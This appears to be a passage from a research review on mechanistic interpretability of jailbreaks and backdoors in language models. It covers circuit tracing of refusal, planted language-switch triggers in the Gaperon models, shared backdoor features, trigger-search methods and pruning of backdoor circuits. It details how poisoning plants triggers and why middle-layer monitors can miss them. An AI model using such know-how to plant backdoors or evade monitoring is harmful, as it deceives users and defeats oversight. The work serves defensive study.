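In 2025, Anthropic researchers used circuit tracing to study a jailbreak in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Circuit tracing looks for the small set of components, called a circuit, that together carry out a behaviour. It represents the model's activity on one prompt as a graph of features, with connections that estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the next token. Researchers can test the graph by turning features up or down.

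In ordinary refusals, general features for harmful requests drew on many narrower features for particular kinds of harmful content. The narrower features seem to come from pretraining, and fine-tuning appears to have joined them into a broader concept. The general features were often active at the line breaks between the user's request and the assistant's turn, much like the signals at the template tokens in open models.

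The jailbreak disguised its request well enough that the model started answering. Some pathways then promoted compliance while others promoted refusal. Features that promote grammar and consistency pushed the model to continue, and it refused only after finishing a sentence. This conflict resembles the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, but here researchers could observe both sides inside the model. It may also explain why a harmful answer can continue for a while after the model has detected the harm.

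Anthropic's example covers a single prompt. The company's researchers say that they published cases where the technique gave useful results, and that in many others it didn't produce a satisfactory explanation. The graph also simplifies a much larger computation. It shows that compliance and refusal can compete in a commercial model, but not how many jailbreaks depend on that competition.

### One explanation or many

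The interventions support a global explanation of what turns refusal on or off. In each of 13 models, a single averaged direction controls refusal. Steering along 11 different directions has nearly the same effect, and optimised suffixes act through the same few template tokens. Ball and colleagues also found that a vector from one type of jailbreak can weaken others, which fits this explanation.

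These experiments support a local explanation of how prompts reach that point. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. A suffix can reduce the request's influence, while a role-play prompt can make the request resemble a coding task. If the early steps differ between attacks, that would help explain why Kirch and colleagues' probes mostly failed on unfamiliar attack methods.

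Chang and colleagues found evidence for both levels by comparing small models with identical safety training. They took the tenth of jailbreak prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from another pretraining run with the same data. The prompts worked about 93% as often there, so much of what makes a jailbreak effective is general. The researchers then subtracted the average strength of each attack template and the average difficulty of each harmful request, which left the effect of combining a particular request with a particular template. This remaining effect correlated more strongly between copies from the same pretraining run than between models from separate runs. The gap between the two correlations was 0.525, up from 0.210 before the subtraction. Some combinations therefore work for reasons specific to one trained model, and those reasons still apply when its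 safety examples are reshuffled.

The evidence best fits an account in which jailbreaks take many local routes that converge on a few common steps just before the answer. Defenders would naturally intervene at these common steps, because one change there can stop attacks that begin very differently. However, a general push towards refusal also affects harmless requests. A local explanation could allow a more precise correction, but only if it applies to more than one prompt. Kumar and Ahuja report which kinds of token LOCA changes across many jailbreaks, but not how often it chooses the same features. If a few features recurred across attacks and requests, the local explanations would begin to form a global one.

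## Circuit tracing of planted triggers

A planted trigger is easier to trace than a jailbreak because researchers know exactly which words activate the backdoor. They can run the same prompt with the trigger, without it, or with similar words in its place, and follow the difference through the network. In 2026, a group at Inria, France's national institute for computing research, published three studies that do this on the Gaperon models.

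### A test bed with harmless triggers

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained these models, which have 1.5, 8 or 24 billion parameters, on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, mainly of English, French and code. Besides the Latin phrase that switches English to French, they planted a second one that switches it to German. Each phrase appeared in 25,600 pretraining passages that began in English and switched language after the phrase, and the models trained on each passage only once. On 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the 1.5B model, 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the 24B model. The German rates were within two percentage points of these.

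A switch of language harms nobody, which matters because others build on the open models that developers release. Kulumba and colleagues also cite evidence that training a model to do something harmful on a trigger can make it behave worse when the trigger is absent. Another advantage is that researchers can measure a shift from English to French directly from next-token scores, without relying on a judge. This works even on a model without chat training, so Souly and colleagues could follow their English-to-German trigger during pretraining.

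A second openly trained family, Apertus, also contains a harmless trigger, which should make it reply in German. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers used very few poisoned examples to limit side effects. *LLM Forensics*, the third Inria study, tested the released models and found that the trigger didn't work reliably. The developers may have used too few examples, since the training data contained 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, well below the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues.

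### Heads that serve both triggers and ordinary language

Lasnier and colleagues began with the question of whether a trigger uses attention heads that already influence the output language. To find the heads that respond to a trigger, they made ten fake triggers per language out of other Latin words, matching the real one in the number of tokens per word. They ran a prompt with a fake trigger and replaced the output of one head with its average output over many runs with the real trigger. Then they measured how much more likely the first token of a French continuation had become:

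effect of a head = ln(probability after patching) − ln(probability before patching)

If patching a head raises that probability from 0.01 to 0.03, for example, its effect is ln 3, or about 1.1. Averaging over many runs removes most of the head's activity that is specific to any one passage.

They found the ordinary language heads in the same way but without triggers. They used English text as the prompt, took the replacement from runs on French text, and again measured the first token of a French continuation. For each model, they listed the ten heads with the largest effects in each experiment and compared the two lists using the Jaccard index, J, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

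In the 8B model, the two French lists of ten heads shared five. Together they contained 15 different heads, so J is 5/15, or 0.33. The German lists shared six heads, giving a J of 6/14, or 0.43. The lowest overlap in any model was three heads, giving a J of 3/17, or 0.18. The 8B model has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), so two random lists of ten would share 10 × 10/1,024, or about 0.1 heads on average, and J would be around 0.005.

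This baseline favours the hypothesis because it treats all 1,024 heads as equally likely to make the list. Heads in late layers influence the next token more directly and would probably rank high in any similar experiment. If only 50 heads were realistic candidates, two random lists would share two heads on average, giving a J of about 0.11. The overlap of three heads could then be due to chance, though the overlap of six would still be hard to explain that way.

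Other results make coincidence less likely. Many of the same language heads also appeared for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in these models, so planting the triggers didn't create these heads. The head that ranked highest on both lists also produced similar output after a trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. For French in the 8B model, the cosine similarity between its average outputs in these two cases was 0.37. Across models and languages, the similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80, while for outputs from different languages it was close to zero.

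Small groups of heads also control the output language in models without a backdoor. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found that fewer than 1% of the heads in several model families contribute strongly to the choice of target language. When they switched off the 1% of heads in Gemma-3-12B that mattered most for language, the model could no longer translate reliably out of English and mixed several languages in one sentence. Translations into English stayed in English. They conclude that English is the model's default and that the language heads override it. Those heads are therefore an obvious route for a trigger that switches the output from English to another language.

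However, the claim that the Gaperon triggers "hijack" language heads has stronger ablation evidence for German than for French. Removing the shared heads made the model much worse at predicting German continuations, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, it made almost no difference in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that these models were trained on so much French that they have spare pathways for producing it. Patching the shared French heads raises the probability of French, so they can carry the trigger's effect, but the trigger seems to work without them.

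### Three stages in the 8B model

Kulumba and colleagues then followed the French trigger through every layer of the 8B model. They took the average score of a set of common French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones. With the trigger at the end of the prompt, this difference was typically about +5.5. When they replaced the trigger's starting vectors with random noise, it fell to about −0.9. They then restored one part of the model's activity at a time and calculated

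recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (triggered − corrupted)

If restoring a component brings the difference up to +3.1, its recovery is (3.1 + 0.9)/(5.5 + 0.9), or about 62%.

In the first stage, attention heads gather information from the trigger tokens at the last token position. At layer 0, restoring the vector at that position alone did almost nothing, while restoring the vectors at all nine trigger tokens recovered the whole effect. By layer 7, restoring the last position alone was nearly enough. Many heads in layers 3 to 7 contributed, none by more than about 3%, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. Lasnier and colleagues had also found that the trigger's signal forms early, within the first quarter of the network in all three models.

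The heads seem to assemble each Latin word first and then add the words together. Scrambling the nine tokens across word boundaries nearly always broke the trigger. When the words were kept whole but reordered, the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five alternative orders, and 69.8% of the time in the fifth, a complete reversal. If each word adds its own vector to the last position, their order doesn't change the sum, which would explain most of these results.

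Backdoors can be more concentrated than this. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single heads in the critical layers of a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cut attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 3% from Kulumba and colleagues, who measured recovered token scores, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the two models store their triggers differently.

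In the second stage, the signal stays at the last position through layers 8 to 30. Kulumba and colleagues found no MLP in these layers that adds to it. To check that the signal was present throughout, they replaced the vector at that position with its corrupted version, one layer at a time, and each replacement removed nearly all of the trigger's effect. The signal therefore passes through a single position, with no copy elsewhere that could restore it later.

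The middle layers also play some part. Attention at layer 17 contributed about 22%, but this varied widely between prompts, and switching it off didn't reliably stop the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues don't know what this attention does. Lasnier and colleagues' results also point to layer 17, where head 26 stood out for both the French and the German trigger.

In the third stage, the MLP in the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words. It accounted for about 62% of the effect, far more than any other component. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that this MLP processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. They have less evidence for this than for the rest of the circuit, because they measured the MLP's contribution only with the trigger and scrambled versions of it, not with ordinary French text.

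Random noise often made the model write nonsense instead of English, so they also repeated the main measurements with a gentler corruption, replacing the trigger with common English words. The results were nearly the same from layer 7 onwards. At layer 3, however, restoring the last position recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% under random noise, so where the first stage begins is less certain than where it ends.

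All these measurements concern the first token after the trigger. Once the model has written a few words of French, its ordinary tendency to continue in the same language could keep the rest of the output in French, much as the first words of an apology lead to a full refusal.

### How hidden the middle route is

Kulumba and colleagues trained language probes on 30 pairs of English and French sentences, but the probes did not detect any of the trigger's signal in layers 17 to 26. The researchers describe this signal as being at right angles to the model's ordinary French direction, and warn that a defence that looks for signs of French in the middle layers would miss the trigger.

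A check by Kulumba and colleagues weakens their claim that the trigger signal is orthogonal to the French direction. They computed that direction by subtracting the vector for each of 30 English sentences from the vector for its French translation, then averaging the differences. This average is meaningful only if the differences point roughly the same way, and the differences did so only in layers 0 to 5. They write that the layers where the trigger is best hidden have no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. They still have the finding that the probes failed while the signal was present, which they support with the replacement experiments, and those don't use the French direction.

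The probes learned to tell whether the text so far is French, which may also explain why they failed, since a triggered prompt is English followed by three Latin words. A model could correctly represent that text as English while also representing that the next word should be French. Kulumba and colleagues could test this by running the same probes on an ordinary English request for a French translation. If the probes also classified that prompt as English until the last layers, the trigger's route would be no more hidden than a normal instruction's.

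Research on models without triggers makes this explanation plausible. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took passages that a model translates well in one direction and badly in the other. They copied the vector at the last position from the good translation run into the bad one, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, which also has 32 layers, the copied vector could switch the output to English from layer 13. It began to carry the passage's content at layer 14, but could change one target language into a closely related one only from layer 24. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) summarises earlier research with similar findings, in which the input language is most distinct in early layers, the output language is most distinct in late layers, and the layers between them are more neutral.

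So an ordinary choice of language can also be hard to find in the middle of a network. The comparison is limited because the late switches were rare. In Gemma-3-4B, the model that Qian and Scherrer examined most closely, at most 12% of outputs changed between related languages. They also group widely used Latin-script languages with English, which switches early, so French might be settled before layer 24.

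### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

Corrupting the last position stops the trigger but can also make the model write nonsense, because everything else the model needs for its next word passes through that position too. The third study, *LLM Forensics*, looked for a smaller part of the computation to remove. It trained sparse autoencoders on the 1.5B and 8B models and sorted the resulting features by two separate tests.

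The first test is whether a feature detects the trigger. The researchers checked whether it was active at the end of 5,000 triggered prompts and inactive on 10,000 ordinary translation requests and 100,000 samples of training text. The translation requests matter because, without them, a feature for "write French next" would look like a trigger detector. They combined the two kinds of error into an F1 score:

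F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One attention feature in the 8B model activated on 99.4% of triggered prompts (its recall), but only 21.3% of its activations came from triggered prompts (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was therefore 0.35 out of a maximum of 1.

The second test is whether the feature controls the behaviour. The researchers switched off up to ten of the best detectors together and counted how often the trigger still worked. They also added single features to 100 English prompts without a trigger, to see whether the model would switch language anyway. An autoencoder rebuilds activity imperfectly, which can stop the trigger even with no features switched off, so they counted a result from switching features off only if the trigger worked at least half the time after rebuilding alone. The table shows six of the results from layer 15 of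 the 8B model, for autoencoders whose training data included extra triggered text.

| Trigger and activity studied | Best F1 | Language switches from steering | Trigger success before ablation | Trigger success after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, residual stream | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| French, attention output | 1.000 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| French, MLP output | 1.000 | 1% | 100% | 98% |
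| German, residual stream | 0.999 | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| German, attention output | 1.000 | 0% | 93% | 96% |
| German, MLP output | 1.000 | 0% | 94% | 90% |

Every row has a nearly perfect detector, but only the residual-stream features gave any real control. Switching them off cut the success of the French trigger by 79 percentage points, and the model mostly went back to English instead of breaking down. This fits the second study, since the residual stream carries the accumulated signal, while a single attention or MLP layer adds only a small part of it. An attention feature can respond to the Latin words every time even if no later layer depends on it.

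Removing the residual features stopped the German trigger completely, but adding any one of them to a normal prompt never produced German. The researchers suggest that the model, which saw very little German, can't be made to write it by a single direction. But when they trained autoencoders on text with the triggers removed, one residual feature at the same layer made the model write German 93% of the time. So layer 15 does have a direction that produces German, but it wasn't among the features they had selected and tested in the other autoencoders.

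The selected features may indicate that a trigger is present without specifying which language to write. In the residual-stream autoencoder behind the table, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger. The two triggers shared strong detectors in 13 of the 27 comparable layers of the 8B model, and in none of 10 layers in the 1B model. Lasnier and colleagues saw a similar trend in attention heads, where the overlap between the two triggers rose from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.43 in the largest. Larger models may develop a common signal that a trigger is present and keep the choice of language partly separate.

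The 89% steering rate for French is the least reliable number in the table. The researchers trained four autoencoders on the residual stream at this layer. A second one reached a steering rate of only 4%, although removing its features still cut the trigger's success from 89% to 28%. The other two stopped the trigger just by rebuilding the activity, so the researchers couldn't apply the ablation test. The evidence that some features are necessary is therefore stronger than the evidence that adding one is enough.

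Features near the output can also mislead. In the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%, and it mostly raised the scores of common French words. With the selected features in that layer switched off, the trigger worked 77% of the time, compared with 71% before. The switch to French has already happened by that layer, and the feature reflects it.

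The gap between detecting and controlling also appears outside backdoors. In Gemma-3-4B, Qian and Scherrer found features that clearly separated Swedish from Norwegian, yet changing them didn't change the language of the output. They also found the opposite, where copying a whole vector made the model write English in 76% to 97% of cases, but no set of features they tried had any effect. Features are one program's way of dividing up the model's activity, and the division needn't match the parts that the model uses.

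The distinction between detecting a behaviour and identifying its cause also applies to a more dangerous kind of backdoor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, discusses simple probes that detected when a "sleeper agent" model was about to switch to harmful behaviour because the prompt gave a certain year. It describes these probes as useful for auditing but unable to support causal claims. A reliable detector is enough to raise an alarm, but repairing the model requires changing a feature that the behaviour depends on. The feature that best predicts the behaviour may not be a cause of it, so removing that feature may not fix the model.

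### Reused at the end, separate in the middle

The first two studies mostly describe different layers, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that a trigger takes over the model's ordinary language components, while Kulumba and colleagues describe a signal that bypasses the model's ordinary representation of French. In the 8B model, the shared French heads that stand out most clearly are in layers 27 and 30, after layers 17 to 26, where the probes fail. A signal can take an unfamiliar form in earlier layers and still end in familiar components, because the model has to raise the scores of French words whatever the reason for writing French.

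The third study helps to settle whether the middle route is separate or only appears so in the probe results. At layer 15, the researchers found features that were active on triggered prompts and almost never on ordinary translation requests. The trigger stopped working when they removed a small set of features that included these. If the trigger had already become a normal request for French by that layer, no such features should have been necessary. The French trigger's success fell by 79 points, and the best single feature accounted for 67 of them, so the result doesn't depend on removing many features at once.

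Training therefore most likely built a new recogniser for the Latin words and a trigger-specific signal in the residual stream, then connected that signal to the existing machinery for French. It is less clear whether the connection happens at layer 17, in the late language heads or elsewhere, though the French trigger seems able to work without the heads it shares with ordinary French. Because the trigger reuses components at the output, a defender who monitors those components will also see every legitimate switch of language.

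The three studies support each other less than independent studies would. Five researchers co-wrote all three, three of those researchers helped build Gaperon, and the second study's results guided where to look in the third. The detailed circuit covers only one trigger in one model. Kulumba and colleagues also tried to trace the German trigger, which works 98.3% of the time in the same model, but their results were too noisy to interpret.

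### From a language switch to a harmful backdoor

Some of these findings should also apply to harmful backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase. *LLM Forensics* predicts that such backdoors will have separate features for detecting the trigger, passing on its effect and changing the output, though not necessarily in the same layers. The probe results also suggest that a monitor trained to recognise a harmful behaviour may detect nothing in the middle layers if the trigger's signal takes a different form until near the end of the network.

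Findings about the output stage are much harder to generalise. Nothing in Gaperon's training discourages French, so the trigger only has to select an ability the model already uses. A trigger that makes a chat model answer dangerous requests has to get past the learned association between harm and refusal, and studying the language switch doesn't show how it does so. Other harmful behaviours, such as bad advice about one country or subtle flaws in computer code, may not depend on any small set of next-token scores, in which case researchers couldn't measure them by subtracting one set of scores from another, as they did with French and English.

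Gaperon's triggers are fixed strings that the models saw 25,600 times each in training data of trillions of tokens. An attacker might instead fine-tune a finished model, or use a trigger such as a topic or a date, which the network would have to recognise by its meaning. *SafeSeek*, which finds backdoor circuits by learning which components it can mask, reported that the circuits for other planted behaviours overlapped little with ordinary components.

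Lasnier and colleagues say the key open question is whether harmful backdoors take over existing circuits in the same way. Their method could help researchers answer it by identifying the heads that matter most when a planted trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, and comparing them with the heads that matter most when the same model refuses without the trigger. A large overlap would suggest that the trigger works through the refusal mechanism, as many jailbreaks seem to do. If the overlap is small, the trigger may bypass that mechanism, and defences that aim to restore refusal might not stop it.

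## Comparisons across attacks: how much of the mechanism is shared

Researchers have to study several attacks with the same method to learn whether they use the same parts of a model, because tracing one trigger through one model covers only that attack. They have done this for quite different kinds of backdoor, but hardly anyone has measured a backdoor and an ordinary jailbreak in the same way, so the evidence for comparing those two is much less direct.

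### Seven backdoors and five recurring features

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for SAE features that different backdoors share. They planted the backdoors already mentioned, which cause harmful compliance, refusals of harmless requests and bad advice tied to one country, and four others. One makes a model print a fixed sentence telling users that they are under surveillance. Another makes a model refuse to help until the prompt contains a password, so its trigger restores normal behaviour. The last two make a model misjudge whether a text is positive or negative. The researchers planted one of these two by editing the weights directly, and all the other backdoors by fine-tuning.

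The study covered six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, but the search for common features took place in Qwen3-8B. Mahmoud and colleagues ran 100 triggered prompts for each backdoor through both the clean model and the backdoored one, and used a public SAE to split the activity into about 65,000 features. For each feature they calculated

shift = (average activity in the backdoored model) − (average activity in the clean model)

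The five recurring features were among the ten most shifted for at least two of the three backdoors (harmful compliance, the password and the fixed sentence). Two random lists of ten would share about 0.0015 features on average, so this overlap isn't a coincidence.

The cause of the overlap is less certain. Both runs contain the trigger, so the shift combines the weight effect with the interaction between the weights and the trigger. If a feature has an activity of 1 in the clean model and 4 in the backdoored one, with or without the trigger, its shift of 3 could put it on the list even though it has nothing to do with the trigger. Fine-tuning on any data might cause such a change. The prompts may also have contributed to the overlap, because the researchers took those for the password and the fixed sentence from the same set of maths problems.

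Mahmoud and colleagues don't report results for a copy of the model fine-tuned on harmless data, which would show how far ordinary training shifts these features. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows how much this kind of control can matter when searching the weights of small fine-tuned models for trigger tokens. In GPT-2-medium and Pythia-410m, a comparison with a single clean fine-tune did not rank a trigger token first in any of three runs. When the researchers also allowed for how much clean fine-tunes differ from one another, a trigger token ranked first in all three.

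The SAE may make backdoors look more alike than they are. It was trained before these backdoors existed, so its features describe the activity of ordinary models. If a backdoor adds a new direction, the SAE can only represent it as a mixture of existing features or leave it out of the reconstruction. *LLM Forensics* reduced this problem by training its own autoencoders, some on extra triggered text.

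The five features are also specific to one model, Qwen3-8B. One of them is number 25,828 in that model's dictionary, while the dictionary for Qwen3-14B has only about 16,000 entries. The researchers had to repeat the search in the other models, so only the procedure carries over between models.

### Turning the features down and up

Mahmoud and colleagues next tested whether the features affect the planted behaviours. The table shows how much attack success fell, in per cent, when they turned down one feature at a time on triggered prompts. They chose the features using the first three backdoors and kept the other four for testing.

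| Planted behaviour | 3459 | 25828 | 33881 | 40485 | 59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 98 | 89 | 98 | 16 | 56 |
| Prints a fixed sentence | 100 | 97 | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Refuses without a password | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Gives bad advice for one country | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| Misjudges sentiment (fine-tuned) | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
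| Misjudges sentiment (edited weights) | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

For each of the three fine-tuned test backdoors, at least one feature cut attack success by more than 80%, but it was not always the same feature. Turning down feature 3459 almost eliminated two of the planted behaviours but had no effect on the refusal backdoor or the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. These results suggest that backdoors use different combinations of a small set of features rather than a single shared feature.

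Some of the reductions may also come from general disruption. A model that writes nonsense isn't giving harmful advice, refusing or printing the fixed sentence, so it would count as cured on all these measures. Random vectors had some of this effect in Ball and colleagues' jailbreak tests. Mahmoud and colleagues report no test with random features, and testing five features on each backdoor made it more likely that at least one would have an effect.

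Turning features up gives better evidence in one case. When feature 25828 was turned up, the model printed the fixed sentence on 98% of prompts that contained no trigger. Damage alone is unlikely to make a model write one particular sentence, and turning up two of the other features produced it only 1% of the time. Turning up feature 3459 produced the bad advice on 78% of prompts that didn't mention the country.

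The sentiment results are much less convincing. Each of the five features made the fine-tuned model misjudge sentiment on 65% to 91% of clean prompts. But a direction taken from 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to any backdoor, such as whether the model is trustworthy, did so 100% of the time. When a task has only two likely answers, a strong push in any of many directions may be enough to make a model always choose the same one.

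A simpler method gave partly similar results. For a single backdoor, the researchers subtracted the model's average activity on clean prompts from its average activity on triggered ones. Steering against the resulting direction reduced harmful compliance by 80%, the refusal backdoor by 77%, the fixed sentence by 62% and the country backdoor by 39%, but had almost no effect on either sentiment backdoor. As with Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors, the different backdoors may share only a later step.

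### Backdoors that don't fit

The sharing has limits, because the way an attacker plants a backdoor can affect which features it uses, even when the output is the same. Turning down the best feature reduced the success of the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor by 96%, but that of the weight-edited version by only 42%.

The password backdoor reverses the usual roles, so the zeros in its row are expected. With no password in the prompt, turning up any of four features bypassed the lock 83% to 100% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features represent a switch between modes of behaviour rather than harmfulness. That would explain how one feature can affect both refusals and harmful answers, but they haven't traced what the features respond to or how later layers use them.

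Another test backdoor didn't use the five common features. Its training data paired the year 2027 with Israeli content, and the model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The common features neither responded strongly nor reliably controlled this bias. Two other features did control it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and topics related to Israel. A backdoor that works through a particular subject may therefore have little in common with one that changes how the model treats a request.

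### What the common features are good for

If backdoors share features, a detector trained on one backdoor should work on others. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the ten features that the harmful-compliance backdoor shifted most. Without retraining it, they tested how well it distinguished triggered prompts from the same prompts with the trigger removed, for the other backdoors in the same model. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.81 in Gemma-3-12B, and in five of the six models it beat a detector based on a single difference in means.

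These averages include the backdoor that the classifier was trained on, and they take the better of two types of classifier for each model. Without the training backdoor, the range falls to 0.56–0.79. The averages leave out the weight-edited backdoor, on which the classifier scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Results for individual backdoors also varied widely. In Llama, one type of classifier scored 0.98 on the password backdoor and the other 0.46. The second also scored 0.21 on the fixed-sentence backdoor, so it usually rated the clean prompts as more suspicious than the triggered ones. A score that far below 0.5 means the features carry a signal, but in the opposite direction from the one in the training backdoor.

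The researchers also used concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) to try to stop backdoors from forming. CAFT removes chosen directions from the model's activity during training, so that training can't easily build a new behaviour on them. They removed the directions of the common features while training on poisoned data as before.

| Model and backdoor | Attack success after ordinary fine-tuning | Attack success after CAFT |
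|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance | 95.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fixed sentence | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, bad advice for one country | 89.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, sentiment | 100.0% | 8.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, bad advice for one country | 32.3% | 29.2% |

The backdoors nearly disappeared in Qwen3-8B, but the method had almost no effect in Gemma. Refusal backdoors were also harder to prevent. Mahmoud and colleagues think this is because they rely on the model's ordinary refusal mechanism, which would suggest that they reuse existing components.

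Like the steering tests, the CAFT experiments lack a control that uses random directions. Removing five random directions might also slow the learning of a backdoor, and CAFT may slow the learning of harmless new skills just as much. For the Gemma models, the researchers ran CAFT at a tenth of their usual learning rate. If the ordinary runs kept the higher rate, the lower rate could account for part of any improvement in those models.

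Tests of general knowledge showed little damage from CAFT in the Gemma and Llama models. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored about 25% with and without CAFT, the same as guessing on four-choice questions, so their scores can't be used to judge whether CAFT preserves ability. Mahmoud and colleagues give no such scores for Qwen3-8B, the model with the best results in the table.

### Searches for triggers that find jailbreaks

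A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the poisoned data might look for the trigger by searching for text that sets off the bad behaviour. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and being negative about one famous person. The triggers included a single word, a phrase, a group of related names and a style of writing. For each setting, they also trained a clean control model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

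The backdoors didn't work reliably in every model. The best harmful-compliance backdoor worked 82% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B but only 22% in Qwen3-4B. The negative-tone backdoor worked 85% of the time in Qwen3-4B but only 5% in OLMo-3-7B. No type of backdoor became steadily easier or harder to plant as model size increased.

Hughes and colleagues tried three searches that use the model's gradients to improve a short string step by step. One also rewarded strings that lowered activity along the refusal direction. The searches never found a planted trigger and instead found strings that worked as general jailbreaks.

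The researchers did better with a cruder method. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens in turn to roughly 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger in the list of candidates, so the test shows that a trigger stands out once someone tries it, not that a defender would think of trying a long phrase or a style.

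Many poisoned models were also vulnerable to random tokens. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, half of the random tokens made it comply with at least 53% of the harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking is uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a defender can use this weakness, because a model that almost any token can jailbreak is suspicious even if nobody finds the trigger.

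The failure of gradient searches to find triggers is only weak evidence that triggers and jailbreaks use different mechanisms. Any string that produces the behaviour counts as a success in these searches. If thousands of strings can jailbreak a model and only one is the trigger, a search will nearly always stop at a jailbreak, whether or not the two share a mechanism.

It is also unclear why a poisoned model is easier to jailbreak even without the trigger. The trigger might have damaged a component that ordinary refusals also need. Or, since the poisoned data contains many examples of harmful compliance, some of what the model learns from them may spread to other prompts.

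### Lowering a signal or disconnecting it

Hughes and colleagues also developed a test that looks at how a string affects refusal inside the model. They start from the activity along the refusal direction and measure how strongly a small change in the input alters that activity's sensitivity to the model's weights. Mathematically, this is the largest singular value, σ, of the matrix of mixed second derivatives with respect to weights and inputs. They then compare its value with and without a candidate string:

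ρ = (σ with the candidate) / (σ without it)

An invented example shows what this can detect. Suppose the refusal activity is g × w × x, where x is how harmful the request looks, w is a weight, and g is how well the two are connected to refusal. The sensitivity to w is g × x, and a change in x alters that sensitivity at the rate g. With w set to 1, a jailbreak and a trigger can lower refusal equally and still differ in ρ:

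| Invented case | x | g | Refusal activity | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Jailbreak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Planted trigger | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

The jailbreak makes the request look less harmful without changing the connection, while the trigger weakens the connection. A trigger that outweighed refusal with a separate signal, as in the earlier toy model, would change neither the refusal activity nor ρ.

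In the poisoned models, nearly all the planted triggers had a ρ below 0.80, while most other tokens with high attack success were above it. If this holds up, the planted triggers interfere with how the model computes refusal, rather than only outweighing the result. Some unplanted strings also had a low ρ. After training with various names for Joe Biden as triggers, Llama-3.1-8B also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with attack success of up to 97% and ρ between 0.14 and 0.22. The model had apparently linked harmful compliance to prominent American politicians in general.

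In an earlier post from the same project, Hughes and colleagues reported that a scan combining the curvature measure with refusal activity recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, versus 0% for the gradient searches. *ToxScreen* doesn't repeat that figure and instead uses ρ to remove false candidates from the token search's list.

This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of triggers and jailbreaks, but its "jailbreaks" are single tokens in models that poisoning had already weakened. It didn't include role-play prompts or optimised suffixes on a clean model. The published plot averages the planted triggers into one point per model size, which hides how much they vary. The cut-off is also uncertain, since it is 0.70 in the method description but 0.80 in the results.

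### Circuits for backdoors and for safety

Researchers can also compare the components that attacks use. *SafeSeek* describes a method that gives every unit in a model an on-off switch and trains the switches to find small circuits. A unit is a single output of a weight matrix or, in some experiments, an attention head. For a backdoor, the method looks for a small circuit that carries out the planted behaviour by itself, while the rest of the model behaves normally without it, even when the trigger is present.

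One study tested three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In Llama, switching off 0.42% of the units reduced the success of a refusal backdoor from 100% to 0%, while the score on a general knowledge test dropped only from 68.8% to 67.2%. For a harmful-compliance backdoor, switching off 0.13% of the units lowered attack success from 90.6% to 5.5%. The third backdoor, which used poetic style to cause wrong labels, was harder to remove on unfamiliar data, where it still worked 30.1% of the time.

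*SafeSeek*'s figures don't support its conclusion that backdoor circuits are separate from the components behind general ability. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, the circuit that can run the backdoor by itself contains about 1.7% of the model's units. The overlap between this circuit and the clean remainder is also 1.70% of the units, so almost the whole circuit belongs to the clean remainder too. The overlap looks small only because *SafeSeek* reports it as a share of the entire model.

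The units whose removal stops the backdoor are also mostly different from the units that can run it. Allowing for rounding in the figures, at most about an eighth of the removed 0.42% can be part of the 1.7% circuit. A few units may connect the trigger to the behaviour, while the rest of the processing happens in parts of the model that serve other purposes.

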